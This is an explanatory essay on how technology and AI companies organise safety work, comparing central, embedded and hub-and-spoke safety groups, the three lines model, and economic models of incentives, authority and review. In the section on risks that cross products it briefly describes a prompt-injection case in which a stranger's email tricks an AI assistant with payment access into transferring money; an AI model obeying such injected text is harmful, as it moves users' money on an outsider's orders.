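# Central safety groups in technology companies: the case for and against separating them from product teams

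## What does a central safety group do, and what separates it from product teams?

A central safety group works on the safety of all of a company's products but does not belong to any of the teams that build them. It goes by various names, such as trust and safety or responsible AI. The group deals with product teams, whose members build, release and run a product or an AI model. Their managers judge them mainly on how well that product or model does.

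Every technology company has to settle who decides that a product is safe enough to release and who does the work of making it safe. A product team can do both by writing and running its own safety checks, fixing the problems they reveal, and then releasing the product. The company can also give all or part of the decision, the work, or both to someone else. Companies have not settled on one arrangement. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. In August, it denied a report, relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that it had disbanded another safety team.

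### Five jobs

"Safety team" can mean people who do any of five different jobs: research, standard-setting, testing, release approval and mitigation. Suppose a chatbot sometimes tells users to swallow a dangerous dose of a medicine. Research means finding out why the model makes this mistake and whether any known method would stop it. Standard-setting means writing a requirement that product teams must meet, such as no more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 test questions. Testing means putting those questions to the chatbot and counting the dangerous answers. Release approval is a required decision, made by someone outside the product team, on whether the chatbot may be released given that count. Mitigation means reducing the number of dangerous answers, perhaps by retraining the model or adding a filter that catches questions about doses.

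A group can do some of these jobs without the others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' published rules on which AI capabilities count as dangerous, which safeguards they require and who decides. Under OpenAI's rules, a Safety Advisory Group reviewed test results and planned safeguards and made recommendations, but the company's leaders made the decision and could do so without the group. Anthropic gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the duty of approving relevant decisions to train or release a model. At Amazon, the team that tested for critical capabilities had no approval role and reported any result above the threshold to senior managers, including the executive in charge of developing the model. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies' practice may differ from their written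 rules.

The jobs also overlap. If a failed test automatically blocks a release, whoever chose the pass mark shares the power to approve releases. A standard that nobody can enforce is effectively advice. Mitigation is somewhat separate from the other jobs because it usually means changing the product, and the product team is normally the one that knows the code.

### Separation comes in degrees

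A safety team can be independent of product teams in some ways and not in others. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), which a committee of outside experts wrote for NASA, distinguishes three kinds of independence for the people who check critical software. They have technical independence if they took no part in writing the software, form their own view of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. They have managerial independence if they answer to an organisation outside the development programme and choose for themselves what to test, how, when, and which problems to pursue. They have financial independence if somebody outside the programme controls their budget, so that a programme short of money cannot take it from them.

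The committee then described four forms of checking, in falling order of independence:

- In the classical form the checkers have all three kinds. For the Trident submarine, one US Navy laboratory wrote the software and a separate one checked it.
- In the modified form the checkers work for a different company from the developers, but the same organisation directs and pays both.
- In the internal form the checkers work for the company that writes the software and report to a different level of its management.
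- In the embedded form they report to the same managers as the developers and sit in the same reviews. What independence they have comes from their own diligence and integrity.

On this scale, a central safety group in a technology company can reach no higher than the internal form, because it works for the firm whose products it checks. When companies argue about how to reorganise, they are therefore choosing among options in the bottom half of the committee's list.

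A safety group can be separate in one way but not in another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director rather than the shuttle programme, which gave it managerial independence. But the programme partly funded its safety work, so the office was not financially independent of the people it was checking.

At least five things can separate a safety group from product teams in a technology company, and an organisation chart shows only the first, the reporting line. *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes the effects of different reporting lines. Having the safety head report to the chief executive visibly signals that the work matters. A safety head who reports to the chief operating officer is closer to the business, and may lose when safety conflicts with revenue. Under the chief legal officer,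 the group may lean towards compliance and have little direct influence on new products.

Budget is another, for the reason the shuttle case shows, and so is the power to appraise safety specialists, set their bonuses and dismiss them. TSPA's guide warns that staff who report to the head of a business unit have an incentive to go along with decisions that consider only growth and profit. Bank supervisors have had the same worry. According to *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, which prevents an executive whose deals the officer has blocked from quietly arranging a replacement.

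A central safety group's power to delay a release can range from a right to comment, to a right to appeal to the chief executive, to a veto. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they examined left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Independent access to information is the easiest part of this separation to overlook. A safety group may have its own budget and direct access to the chief executive but still depend on the product team for every test result. It then sees only what the product team chooses to share, and may not realise this.

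More separation has drawbacks as well as benefits. The US Air Force told the National Research Council's committee that independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that their mere presence gave developers a reason to be careful. It also reported that findings took longer to reach the people who could use them when the checkers were further removed from daily development.

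### Four arrangements

Combining the five jobs with the degrees of separation gives a great many possible designs, but most real ones lie near one of four.

In a fully central arrangement, a single group does all the safety work. TSPA's guide describes this group as writing the policies, enforcing them and advising product teams during design. One person is accountable for the result, and users meet the same rules in every product. But other departments may come to see the group as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to meetings about new products.

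A fully embedded arrangement has no central group. Safety specialists sit inside each business unit and report to its head, which brings them into design decisions early. It can also make practices inconsistent across units. TSPA's guide describes a company where each service builds its own way of reporting abuse, and separate reviewers who never speak to each other reach contradictory decisions. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) similarly reports that decentralised organisations often had no single route for escalating high-risk AI projects, and that a business unit might deal with an incident without anyone elsewhere in the organisation learning from it.

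In the hub-and-spoke model, a small central group sets standards and works through named safety staff in each product team. Microsoft uses this term for its own AI governance, which it describes in *Responsible AI*. The hub is the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's Responsible AI Standard and reports to the board of directors. The spokes are "champions" in each part of the company, who advise developers and review their assessments. An engineering team registers a new AI system in an internal tool while still designing it, and names the champion who should review it. Before release, the team documents the data the system will use, the harms it might do and the mitigations. Experts from the central office, security, privacy and other teams join the review if the use is sensitive or the system includes generative AI. Teams must notify the central office of sensitive uses, which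 Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines as those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. The central office therefore sets rules for every AI system but closely reviews only some of them, although the generative AI criterion presumably covers a large share of new projects by now.

The last arrangement is a central research group with no say over releases. Its members study how models fail, publish papers and build tools, and product teams use the results if they wish. The group can look much like a fully central one from outside, with a head, a budget and "safety" in its name.

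The table shows who would typically hold each job. Real companies deviate from it in all sorts of ways.

| Job | Fully central | Fully embedded | Hub-and-spoke | Central research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Central group | Embedded staff, if anyone | Central group | Central group |
| Standards | Central group | Each business unit | Central group | Each product team |
| Testing | Central group | Embedded staff | Product teams, with named safety staff | Product teams |
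| Release approval | Central group | None: the unit's own head decides | Named safety staff; central group for sensitive cases | None: product teams decide |
| Mitigation | Central group, with product teams | Product teams, with embedded staff | Product teams | Product teams |

### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide this sort of work using the three lines model, also called the three lines of defence. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), which set out what supervisors expect of banks, give a standard definition. The first line is the business, which owns the risks it takes and has to manage them. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which identify, measure, monitor and report risk across the whole bank, independently of the business. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the arrangement works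 and gives assurance to the board.

Suppose a bank's lending desk wants to finance a block of flats. The desk assesses the borrower, and if the loan goes bad, the loss counts against the desk's results. The risk function has capped the bank's total lending to property developers and monitors that total, which no single desk can see. A year later, the internal auditors check a sample of files to see whether the desks kept to the cap and whether the risk function noticed any breaches.

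The Basel Committee and the internal audit profession disagree about how independent the second line should be. The Committee counts risk management and compliance among the functions with a responsibility "independent from management". According to the Chartered IIA's *New lines*, however, first-line and second-line roles are both management responsibilities, and nobody who holds one can be independent of management. On that reading, only internal audit is fully independent, and a risk function is a part of management whose job is to disagree with another part. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a revised version of the model in July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that its core structure is unchanged.

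*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to an AI company. The first line would be the managers who run research and product development. Responsibility would start with the manager of an individual AI product in a large technology company, or with the lead researcher on a project in a medium-sized laboratory, such as OpenAI or DeepMind at the time. Ultimate responsibility would rest with a single executive, such as the chief technology officer, because splitting it between several tends to dilute it. The second line would be the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team, under a chief compliance officer or chief legal officer. They would supply expertise the first line lacks, draft policies and templates, and challenge the first line's handling of risk. Internal auditors would form the third line and report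 to the board, which otherwise gets nearly all its information from executives.

Schuett found no public evidence that any large technology company or AI laboratory had adopted this model. Most of the large companies had risk and audit teams, but these focused more on lawsuits and reputation than on harm to society. Laboratories usually had neither. They did have technical safety, ethics and policy teams, but the members rarely saw themselves as responsible for managing risk. Schuett advised against simply giving these teams second-line duties. Three years later, Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied had described a central function coordinating all its AI risk work, and seven had made no commitment to involve internal audit.

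A central safety group fits the three lines imperfectly. Mitigation clearly belongs to the first line and setting standards to the second, but release approval is harder to place. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only advises, and in the first if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. By that logic, a safety group with a veto shares some responsibility for running the business. This difficulty arises in practice. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's framework whether its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases, belonged to the first line or the second.

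The model's popularity is also weak evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75 per cent of internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and calls the case for using it in AI companies largely theoretical. Its critics say that second-line staff are too close to the people making the money, often lack the skill to challenge them, and give everyone else a false sense of security.

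### An invented company

To compare these arrangements, imagine a technology company with 2,000 engineers in 40 product teams of 50. It also has a central safety group of 20 people. The product teams make a total of 30 releases a week. Most are small changes to existing products, but occasionally one is a new AI model.

A safety group of 20 people has 100 working days a week. If the group is fully central and reviews every release, each release gets a little over three days of one person's time, assuming nobody does research, writes standards or takes leave. If the company embeds the group's members in product teams instead, each member covers two teams and is the one safety specialist among 100 engineers.

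Under hub-and-spoke, one engineer in every product team might spend a day a week on safety. That adds 40 days a week, the equivalent of eight full-time staff, though managers still judge those engineers on the product. If product teams then refer one release in ten to the central group, it sees three a week. It could spend more than 16 days of staff time on each and still keep half its time for standards and research. This depends on product teams referring the releases that most need review. If the 20 people are instead a research group with no say over releases, they have all 100 days for research, and the product teams decide for themselves whether each week's 30 releases are safe to ship.

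## Why might the people who build a product be poor judges of its safety?

The engineers who build a product usually know it better than anyone else, which is a good reason to let them judge its safety. The case against this is that even careful, honest engineers can be swayed by what their managers are able to see and reward. Economists developed the main arguments in the 1990s, with teachers, builders and government ministers in mind rather than programmers.

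### Rewarding what a manager can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them. A school can test pupils' basic skills but has no good test of curiosity. If it pays teachers by test scores, they have a reason to drop everything else. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

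In the simplest version of their model, time spent on one task leaves less time for the others. Without a bonus, the worker will put in a certain number of hours and does not mind how the employer divides them. A bonus for the measurable task makes the worker put in more hours, but also makes the worker want to spend all of them on that task, because time spent on anything else earns no bonus.

Suppose an engineer has ten free hours a week, and the manager can count releases but cannot tell how safe they are. Each hour spent on releases is worth $100 to the company. Each of the first four hours spent looking for dangerous flaws averts $300 of expected harm, and after that the engineer finds nothing more. The best division is four hours on safety and six on releases, which is worth $1,800 a week, and an engineer on a fixed salary has no reason to refuse that division.

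Now the company adds a bonus of $20 for every hour's progress on releases. The engineer finds four more hours in the week and spends all 14 on releases. That work is worth $1,400, and after paying $280 in bonuses the company keeps $1,120. This is $680 a week less than it made before the bonus, even though the engineer is working more. Tying promotion to launches would have much the same effect.

The company could solve the problem by also paying for safety work, if it could observe that work. Suppose instead that it can only reward engineers for a year without a serious incident. Suppose also that spending the four hours a week on safety cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Spending them on releases would earn the engineer $4,000 in bonuses over a 50-week year. The prize for an incident-free year would have to be $400,000 to match that, because the safety work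 raises the chance of winning it by only one percentage point. The company would nearly always pay the prize, even to engineers who had done no safety work.

For one measurable and one unmeasurable task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus can be written as:

bonus per hour = (R − kS) / (1 + rvc)

R is the value to the company of one more hour on releases, S is the value of one more hour on safety, and k is the number of safety hours that each extra release hour displaces. If R is $100, S is $150 and k is 0.5, the numerator, R − kS, is $25. If k is 0.8, it is −$20, and the company would do best to discourage releases slightly. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the worker dislikes risk (r), when the measure of releases is noisy (v), and when it takes a large rise in the bonus to get the worker to put in another hour (c).

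Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that the best bonus is zero if the measurable work is worthless without the unmeasurable work. They use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to see. The builder would save time by being less courteous and less careful about details. A bonus can still be worthwhile if the measurable work has value on its own. If each of the engineer's four safety hours averted only $100 of harm, the fixed salary would yield $1,000 a week and the bonus $1,120, so the company should pay the bonus.

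### Weaker rewards, or two people

One remedy is to reward releases less strongly, though the employer would lose the four extra hours. The other is to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, each task should have one person responsible for it. The tasks that are easiest to measure should go to one worker and the hardest to another, even if the two are equally good at everything. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest.

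Two engineers on fixed salaries, each dividing the week as before, earn the company $3,600. Suppose instead that one takes the bonus and spends 14 hours on releases, worth $1,400. The other stays on a fixed salary, does all eight hours of safety checks, worth $2,400, and spends the remaining two hours on releases, worth $200. After paying the $280 bonus, the company has $3,720, or $120 more than with both on fixed salaries.

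So splitting the work is worthwhile when strong rewards draw out much more effort and the tasks can be separated. In this example, the gain disappears if the first engineer's haste adds more than $120 a week of harm that the second one misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom accept that an employer cannot always separate quality from output, since a worker may trade care for speed within a single task. A second person can test a finished chatbot with hostile questions, but only the person writing its code can write it carefully. The argument for two people is therefore much stronger for testing than for mitigation.

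Rules can also partly replace rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should restrict competing activities, such as personal phone calls and outside business, most tightly when they cannot measure the main job well. A two-week ban on releases works in a similar way, because an engineer who spends that time on safety gives up no bonus.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond to measurement problems as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on whether electronics firms sold through their own staff or through independent representatives. The best predictor of a firm using its own staff was how hard its managers found it to measure each person's sales. Selling components is very different from testing AI models, however, so this supports only the general idea.

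### Paying two people to disagree

The multitask model is about how people divide their time. But a company could hire an analyst whose only job is to investigate whether a product should be released. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to hire two analysts instead, one to argue for release and one to argue against it. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates its model compactly.

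Suppose a company has a chatbot on limited trial and can release it to everyone, withdraw it or continue the trial. If there is evidence of large benefits and none of serious harm, the company should release it. If there is evidence only of serious harm, the company should withdraw it. If there is evidence of both or of neither, the trial should continue. Finding evidence takes effort, which the company cannot verify. The company also cannot write a contract that depends on the evidence, so it has to tie rewards to the decision.

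If a single analyst has to investigate both benefits and harms, it makes sense for them to stop looking once they have found evidence of benefits. Evidence of harm would cancel it out, so the trial would continue and the analyst would look the same as someone who had found nothing.

Suppose each search takes effort worth $1,000 to the analyst and has a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence, whatever the other search finds. An analyst who searches one side has a 40 per cent chance of changing the decision. Searching both sides raises that only to 48 per cent, the chance that exactly one search succeeds. To make the second search worthwhile, the company must offer $12,500 for a changed decision. It then pays an average of $6,000 for $2,000 worth of work.

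With two advocates, one is rewarded only if the company releases the chatbot and the other only if the company withdraws it. If both search for evidence, each has a 24 per cent chance of earning the reward, and an advocate who doesn't search has no chance. A reward of about $4,170 is enough to persuade each of them to search, and the company pays the pair $2,000 on average. If a search has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding evidence, no reward tied to the company's decision will persuade one analyst to do both searches.

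A product team already advocates for release, because its managers judge it on the product's success. In this example, if nobody searches for harm, the company releases the chatbot 40 per cent of the time. In two-fifths of those releases, or 16 per cent of all cases, a search would have found evidence that should have stopped the release. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that reward good evidence directly, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial investigators.

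Beniers and colleagues point out that if both advocates search over the same period, an early discovery by one can leave the other with little to gain by carrying on, and the company has to pay extra to prevent this. The company saves money by having one search first and then setting the other's reward based on the result. European budgets work roughly like this, with spending ministries making their case before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough. A safety review that begins when the product team submits its case has the same advantage and drawback.

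Advocates also need someone to decide between them. *Socially Responsible Agencies* (Tirole, 2023) compares this referee to a prime minister who settles a dispute between two ministries. The model supports a safety group that looks for reasons not to release a product and presents them to someone else, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does under the company's published rules. It gives much less support to a safety group with a veto, which would be both advocate and judge. It also assumes that the referee wants the right decision, which may not be true of a chief executive whose investors are waiting for a launch.

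A narrower job can also make people easier to hold to account. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, found that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions, and weaker still when outsiders cannot tell which mission it is pursuing. A product manager in charge of both speed and safety can blame a late launch on caution and a dangerous one on the deadline, but a head of safety cannot use the deadline as an excuse.

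### Harms outside the team's accounts

Suppose a new feature earns its product team $2 million a year. It also costs the rest of the company $500,000 in complaints and lost trust, and costs people outside the company $3 million. The feature is a success by the team's accounts. The company gains $1.5 million overall, but there is a net loss of $1.5 million once the costs to people outside it are included.

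A central safety group that answers to the chief executive can correct the first of these gaps, since it can count the $500,000. It has no reason to count the $3 million unless the company's leaders care about outsiders or the law makes the company pay. Tirole describes how German carmakers agreed to break limits on diesel fumes, partly by fitting smaller tanks for the fluid that cleans the exhaust. This gave buyers more boot space but harmed outsiders who breathed the air. Moving the safety engineers to another department would not have changed what the companies stood to gain.

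The weight a company gives to harm to outsiders depends partly on whether anyone can trace that harm to the company. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), people can fairly easily trace the failure of a single AI system to its developer, whose reputation then suffers. When a failure comes from several systems interacting, responsibility is unclear, so companies have less reason to study the problem. A separate safety group inside one company would have the same weak incentive.

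### Risks that cross products

Some risks arise only when products are combined. One team might let a company's AI assistant read email, while another lets it make payments. Each feature can pass its own tests, but together they may let a stranger send an email that tricks the assistant into transferring money. With 40 product teams there are 780 pairs of products to consider, and nobody is responsible for checking them unless the company assigns the job.

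Even a team that noticed such a risk might not investigate it. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) models a firm with two products in which each piece of information is relevant to the design of both and takes effort to obtain. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and would save each of 40 teams $1,000. The company as a whole would save $40,000, but a team that paid for the investigation alone would spend $10,000 to save $1,000.

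A bank addresses the same problem when it caps its total lending to property developers, though whether banks with stronger risk functions make safer loans is a separate question. By this argument, someone needs to be responsible for the shared risk and have time to study it. That could be a central safety group, but for the email and payment features it could equally be one engineer with access to both.

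### The reviewer's incentives

If a release that a separate reviewer approved causes harm, everyone can find the approval, but if the reviewer blocks a release that would have been harmless, nobody finds out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning therefore also applies to the reviewer, who will put too much effort into avoiding harmful approvals.

Suppose a release is worth $500,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $6 million incident. The expected harm is $120,000, so the company should approve it. But a reviewer who gets no credit for the $500,000 and might lose their job over the incident is better off refusing. Blocking 100 such releases would prevent about two incidents, saving $12 million, but would cost the company $50 million.

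Reviewers can also be biased toward approval. Product teams notice every delay, needless or not, and complain about it. If their managers influence a reviewer's appraisal, blocking a product becomes riskier for the reviewer than approving it. The reviewer may gradually come to share the interests of the people under review, a process known as capture. Whether a reviewer is more afraid of blocking a safe product or approving an unsafe one probably depends on who conducts the appraisal. Judging reviewers by the number of safety flaws they find would not solve the problem, because they could meet any target by reporting trivial ones.

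In the advocates model, a reviewer can properly look only for harm because a referee also hears the other side. If the reviewer has a veto that no one can appeal, that one-sided review decides the outcome.

### Do these assumptions fit technology companies?

Some safety problems can be measured directly. For example, a company can count a chatbot's dangerous answers and reward the product team for reducing them. Rare and severe failures are the hardest to measure, and the case for a separate safety group is strongest there. Test scores can also mislead. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, on AI safety benchmarks, warns that companies can present general gains in capability as gains in safety by reporting scores that rise with both. It advises developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved by more than capability alone would explain. A bonus tied to a score that rises with capability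 would pay a product team for work it was going to do anyway.

Engineers may also care about safety for its own sake. The engineer in the example gave up safety work for $20 an hour, but someone with a stronger conscience would not. When the rewards for launching are small, this weakens the argument that people who build a product are poor judges of its safety. It weakens the argument less when a promotion is at stake or colleagues are waiting for the release.

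Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or hide evidence, which may not hold where a safety group relies on the product team for test results. They also assume that evidence is conclusive once found, but two competent engineers can disagree about whether a worrying output from an AI model matters.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that building a product may well make it easier to check, because the builder already knows where the weak points are. Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model excludes the possibility that one task makes another easier. Their general formula allows for it with a negative k, in which case rewarding the measurable task can encourage the other. In the example with two engineers, separation was worth $120 a week. If the checker doesn't know the code and needs ten hours for the checks instead of eight, no time is left for releases and the company's total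 falls to $3,520. The company would then do better to leave the checks with the builders and pay them both a fixed salary.

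## Why might a separate safety group know too little or be ignored?

Besides being slow, a checker who doesn't know the code may never learn enough to disagree with the product team, and may sign anyway.

### The right to decide, without the knowledge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

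In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one project would do real damage, so neither will pick blindly. Each investigates and learns either everything or nothing. A boss who learns which project is best chooses it, whatever the subordinate wants. A boss who learns nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, because on average it is better than no project. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead.

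In this example, the boss is a central safety group, the subordinate is a product team, and the projects are versions of a chatbot with different safeguards. Every release needs the group's approval. The group is informed 20 per cent of the time and the product team 80 per cent, independently of each other. The group therefore makes the choice itself in 20 per cent of cases. In 64 per cent, only the product team is informed, and the group accepts its proposal. In the other 16 per cent, neither is informed and nothing is released. The group thus approves a release in 84 per cent of cases, but the product team made the choice in about three-quarters of those.

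The right to overrule matters even less often than that, because it changes the outcome only when both sides are informed, which happens 16 per cent of the time, and want different versions. If they disagree in half of those cases, the group's formal authority makes a difference 8 per cent of the time. In the other 92 per cent, a group that could only give advice would have got the same result.

The 64 per cent figure depends on the assumption that the product team's favourite version is never worse for the company than no release at all. That may be false for a dangerous product, in which case an uninformed reviewer should not approve by default. Aghion and Tirole point out that if a subordinate can prove which projects are harmless, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve anything until that proof arrives. A safety group could likewise insist on test results, provided it can verify them,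 instead of accepting an engineer's word that the filter works.

Product teams may also be less willing to report problems to a group with a veto than to one that only advises. In the model, a team with an 80 per cent chance of being informed will help the group investigate only if the group's preferred version is worth more than 80 per cent as much to the team as the team's own preferred version. A team that nobody can overrule always gains by helping, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold under more realistic assumptions.

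### When more review means less checking

The obvious cure for ignorance is for the group to investigate more. The trouble is that a product team that expects to lose the argument has less reason to find out which version is best. In a simple case, the team picks its own chance of being informed, e, to maximise:

(1 − E)eb − be²/2

E is the group's chance of being informed, b is what the team gains from getting its favourite version, and the last term is the effort the team spends on finding out. The team's best choice is e = 1 − E, which is 80 per cent when E is 20 per cent, as in the example. The table compares this case with one in which the group has raised E to 50 per cent.

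| | Group informed 20% of the time | Group informed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Product team informed | 80% | 50% |
| Group truly decides | 20% | 50% |
| Product team truly decides | 64% | 25% |
| Nobody informed, no release | 16% | 25% |

Whether the extra review improves decisions depends on how often the two sides agree. If they want the same version half the time, the review raises the share of cases in which the group gets the version it wants from 52 per cent to 62.5. If they agree nine times in ten, the company pays for a review that lowers that share from 77.6 per cent to 72.5.

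In *The Lure of Authority* (2012), Fehr, Herz and Wilkening tested the model in a laboratory, where players could pay to learn which projects were valuable. The model's main predictions about the direction of each effect held, but people reacted to authority more strongly than it allows. Between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates, depending on the version of the game, made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing and was nearly always worth it. Those in control made more effort than was profitable, and they gave up control in only about 40 per cent of the cases where doing so would have raised their expected earnings.

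Whether subordinates see the arrangement as legitimate also seems to matter. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, used the same game and made it look less legitimate for the boss to keep control, without changing the subordinates' financial incentives. The subordinates' effort fell by about 7 per cent. These players were searching for a coloured card on a screen, whereas engineers have professional pride and colleagues to answer to, so the size of either effect in a technology company is unknown.

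The argument doesn't apply to a large class of safety work. Aghion and Tirole note that when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes the subordinate behave better. A group that checks whether a chatbot gives more than one dangerous answer in 10,000 is applying a standard known in advance, so checking more often should get more effort from the product team. Closer monitoring discourages the team when its task is to find out something new, such as which of several untried designs is safest.

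### Thirty releases and twenty reviewers

The invented company, with its central group of 20 and its 30 releases a week, would struggle to exceed the 20 per cent in the example. If a full review takes three person-weeks, 20 reviewers can finish fewer than seven a week, even if they do nothing else. The company would need 90 reviewers to review every release.

The group could make every release wait its turn. The queue would grow by more than 23 releases a week, and after ten weeks a new release would have 233 others ahead of it and wait about 35 weeks. Someone would let the product teams bypass the group long before the wait got that long.

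Slow approval can do harm even when delays are not extreme. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 600 government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, shifting authority over purchases from monitors to the officers. This cut prices by 9 per cent without reducing quality, and the gain was larger where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. But prices are easier to check than hidden flaws in an AI model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of slow approval than about whether product teams should approve their own releases.

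The company could instead give every release a shallow check of about three days, compared with 15 for a full review. The approval would look the same to anyone outside the group.

The remaining option is to sort releases by risk and fully review the six or so that seem most dangerous. But the group has to guess which those are before it has reviewed them. If it uses a short questionnaire that picks out 80 per cent of the dangerous releases, the other 20 per cent get no review. The people filling in the questionnaire also work for the product team. Sorting this way is still much better than choosing six at random, which would pick up only 20 per cent of the dangerous releases. The company can also reduce the number of releases that need a review, for instance by giving product teams shared tools with built-in safeguards.

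In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best firm always gives a boss more subordinates than the boss can comfortably oversee, because a boss with no time to interfere cannot discourage their initiative. By this reasoning, a safety group that is too small could be useful, but only if the product team puts its initiative into safety. A team that gets a bonus for launches has a reason to put it into launches instead.

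### Arriving late

A group that first sees a product when it is ready for release has little time to learn about it, and every day it takes visibly delays the release. Aghion and Tirole compare this position to that of company directors who get involved only once the annual report is finished, and then usually have to approve it.

Their model shows when a hurried approval is rational. Suppose the product team's version is worth 80 per cent as much to the company as the best version, and each week of review has a 5 per cent chance of finding the best one. Another week of review gives up 0.8 of a week's profit from the best version. If a rival will make the product obsolete in a year, finding the best version would add 20 per cent of that weekly profit for about 52 weeks. A 5 per cent chance of that gain is worth 0.52 of a week's profit, so the group should approve at once. If the product will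 last two years, the chance is worth 1.04 weeks' profit, and the group should review for another week. This calculation includes only the company's profits. If the wrong version could do harm that money can't easily undo, the group has a reason to wait even when the product will be obsolete in months.

The answer is to start reviewing earlier, while the product team is still designing. Early review takes more of the group's time because there is no finished report to build on and some of the designs it studies will never be released. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate may delay a proposal the boss would dislike, hoping that urgency will get it approved. A reviewer who suspects this should examine late proposals most closely.

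### "Safety is their job"

A product team that believes somebody else is catching its mistakes has less reason to catch them itself. Suppose one release in 20 has a flaw that would cost the team $60,000, and a $2,000 check would always find it. With no central group, the check saves the team $3,000 on average, so the team does it. The company then sets up a central group that the team believes will catch 60 per cent of such flaws. The check now saves the team only $1,200 on average, so the team drops it. If the group has time to review only one release in five, four-fifths of the flaws get through, whereas the team's own check would have caught them all.

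In Aghion and Tirole's model, when several bosses share the benefit of overseeing one subordinate, each has less reason to investigate. Under some assumptions about how burdensome effort is, the bosses together learn less than one would alone. A company where safety, security, privacy and legal staff all sign off on a release may have this problem if each assumes that another has read the file properly.

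One answer is to make flaws expensive for the product team even when the central group finds them. If each flaw causes a delay that costs the team $40,000, the team's own check is worth $2,400 again and the team resumes it. This is also an argument for leaving mitigation with the product team, so that the people who made the mistake have to fix it. But a team that loses money on every flaw the central group finds will be less willing to show the group where to look.

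### Standards on paper

A central group may write excellent standards that change very little. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures because courts, governments and the public expect them to. Safety was one of their examples. As it became a public issue with its own professions and laws, organisations set up safety programmes and hired safety professionals. This brings legitimacy, which helps an organisation get money and survive, whether or not the programme makes anyone safer.

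An organisation's official rules often fit its work badly because the rules are general and the cases are particular, and following them to the letter is expensive. Strict inspection would expose the mismatch, so organisations tend to separate the formal structure from the daily work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Inspection becomes a ceremony, goals become vague, and managers avoid collecting figures on results. A decoupled hospital counts the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures. This can happen without anyone lying, because everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing the job properly.

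Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which a customer or a government can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are much harder to declare defective. By that test, a standard against common, countable failures, such as a chatbot's wrong answers about medicine doses, is fairly safe from decoupling. A standard meant to prevent a rare disaster is more vulnerable, because a team that ignores the standard will usually have the same record as a team that follows it.

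The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her work, she argued in 1992 that the US Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, which left employers to define it themselves and measure their own compliance. Edelman (2016) argued in *Working Law* that judges came to defer to these symbolic structures, so an anti-discrimination policy could count in an employer's favour even if it did little about discrimination.

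A standard that requires "adequate testing" is easy to evade. A product team can decide that 50 easy questions are adequate, pass, and file the form. A year later, the central group reads the forms and reports that every team complies. A more precise standard, such as a pass mark of at most one dangerous answer in 10,000 on questions the team has not seen, is harder to evade. But it makes the team work towards passing the test, which is a problem when the test misses what matters.

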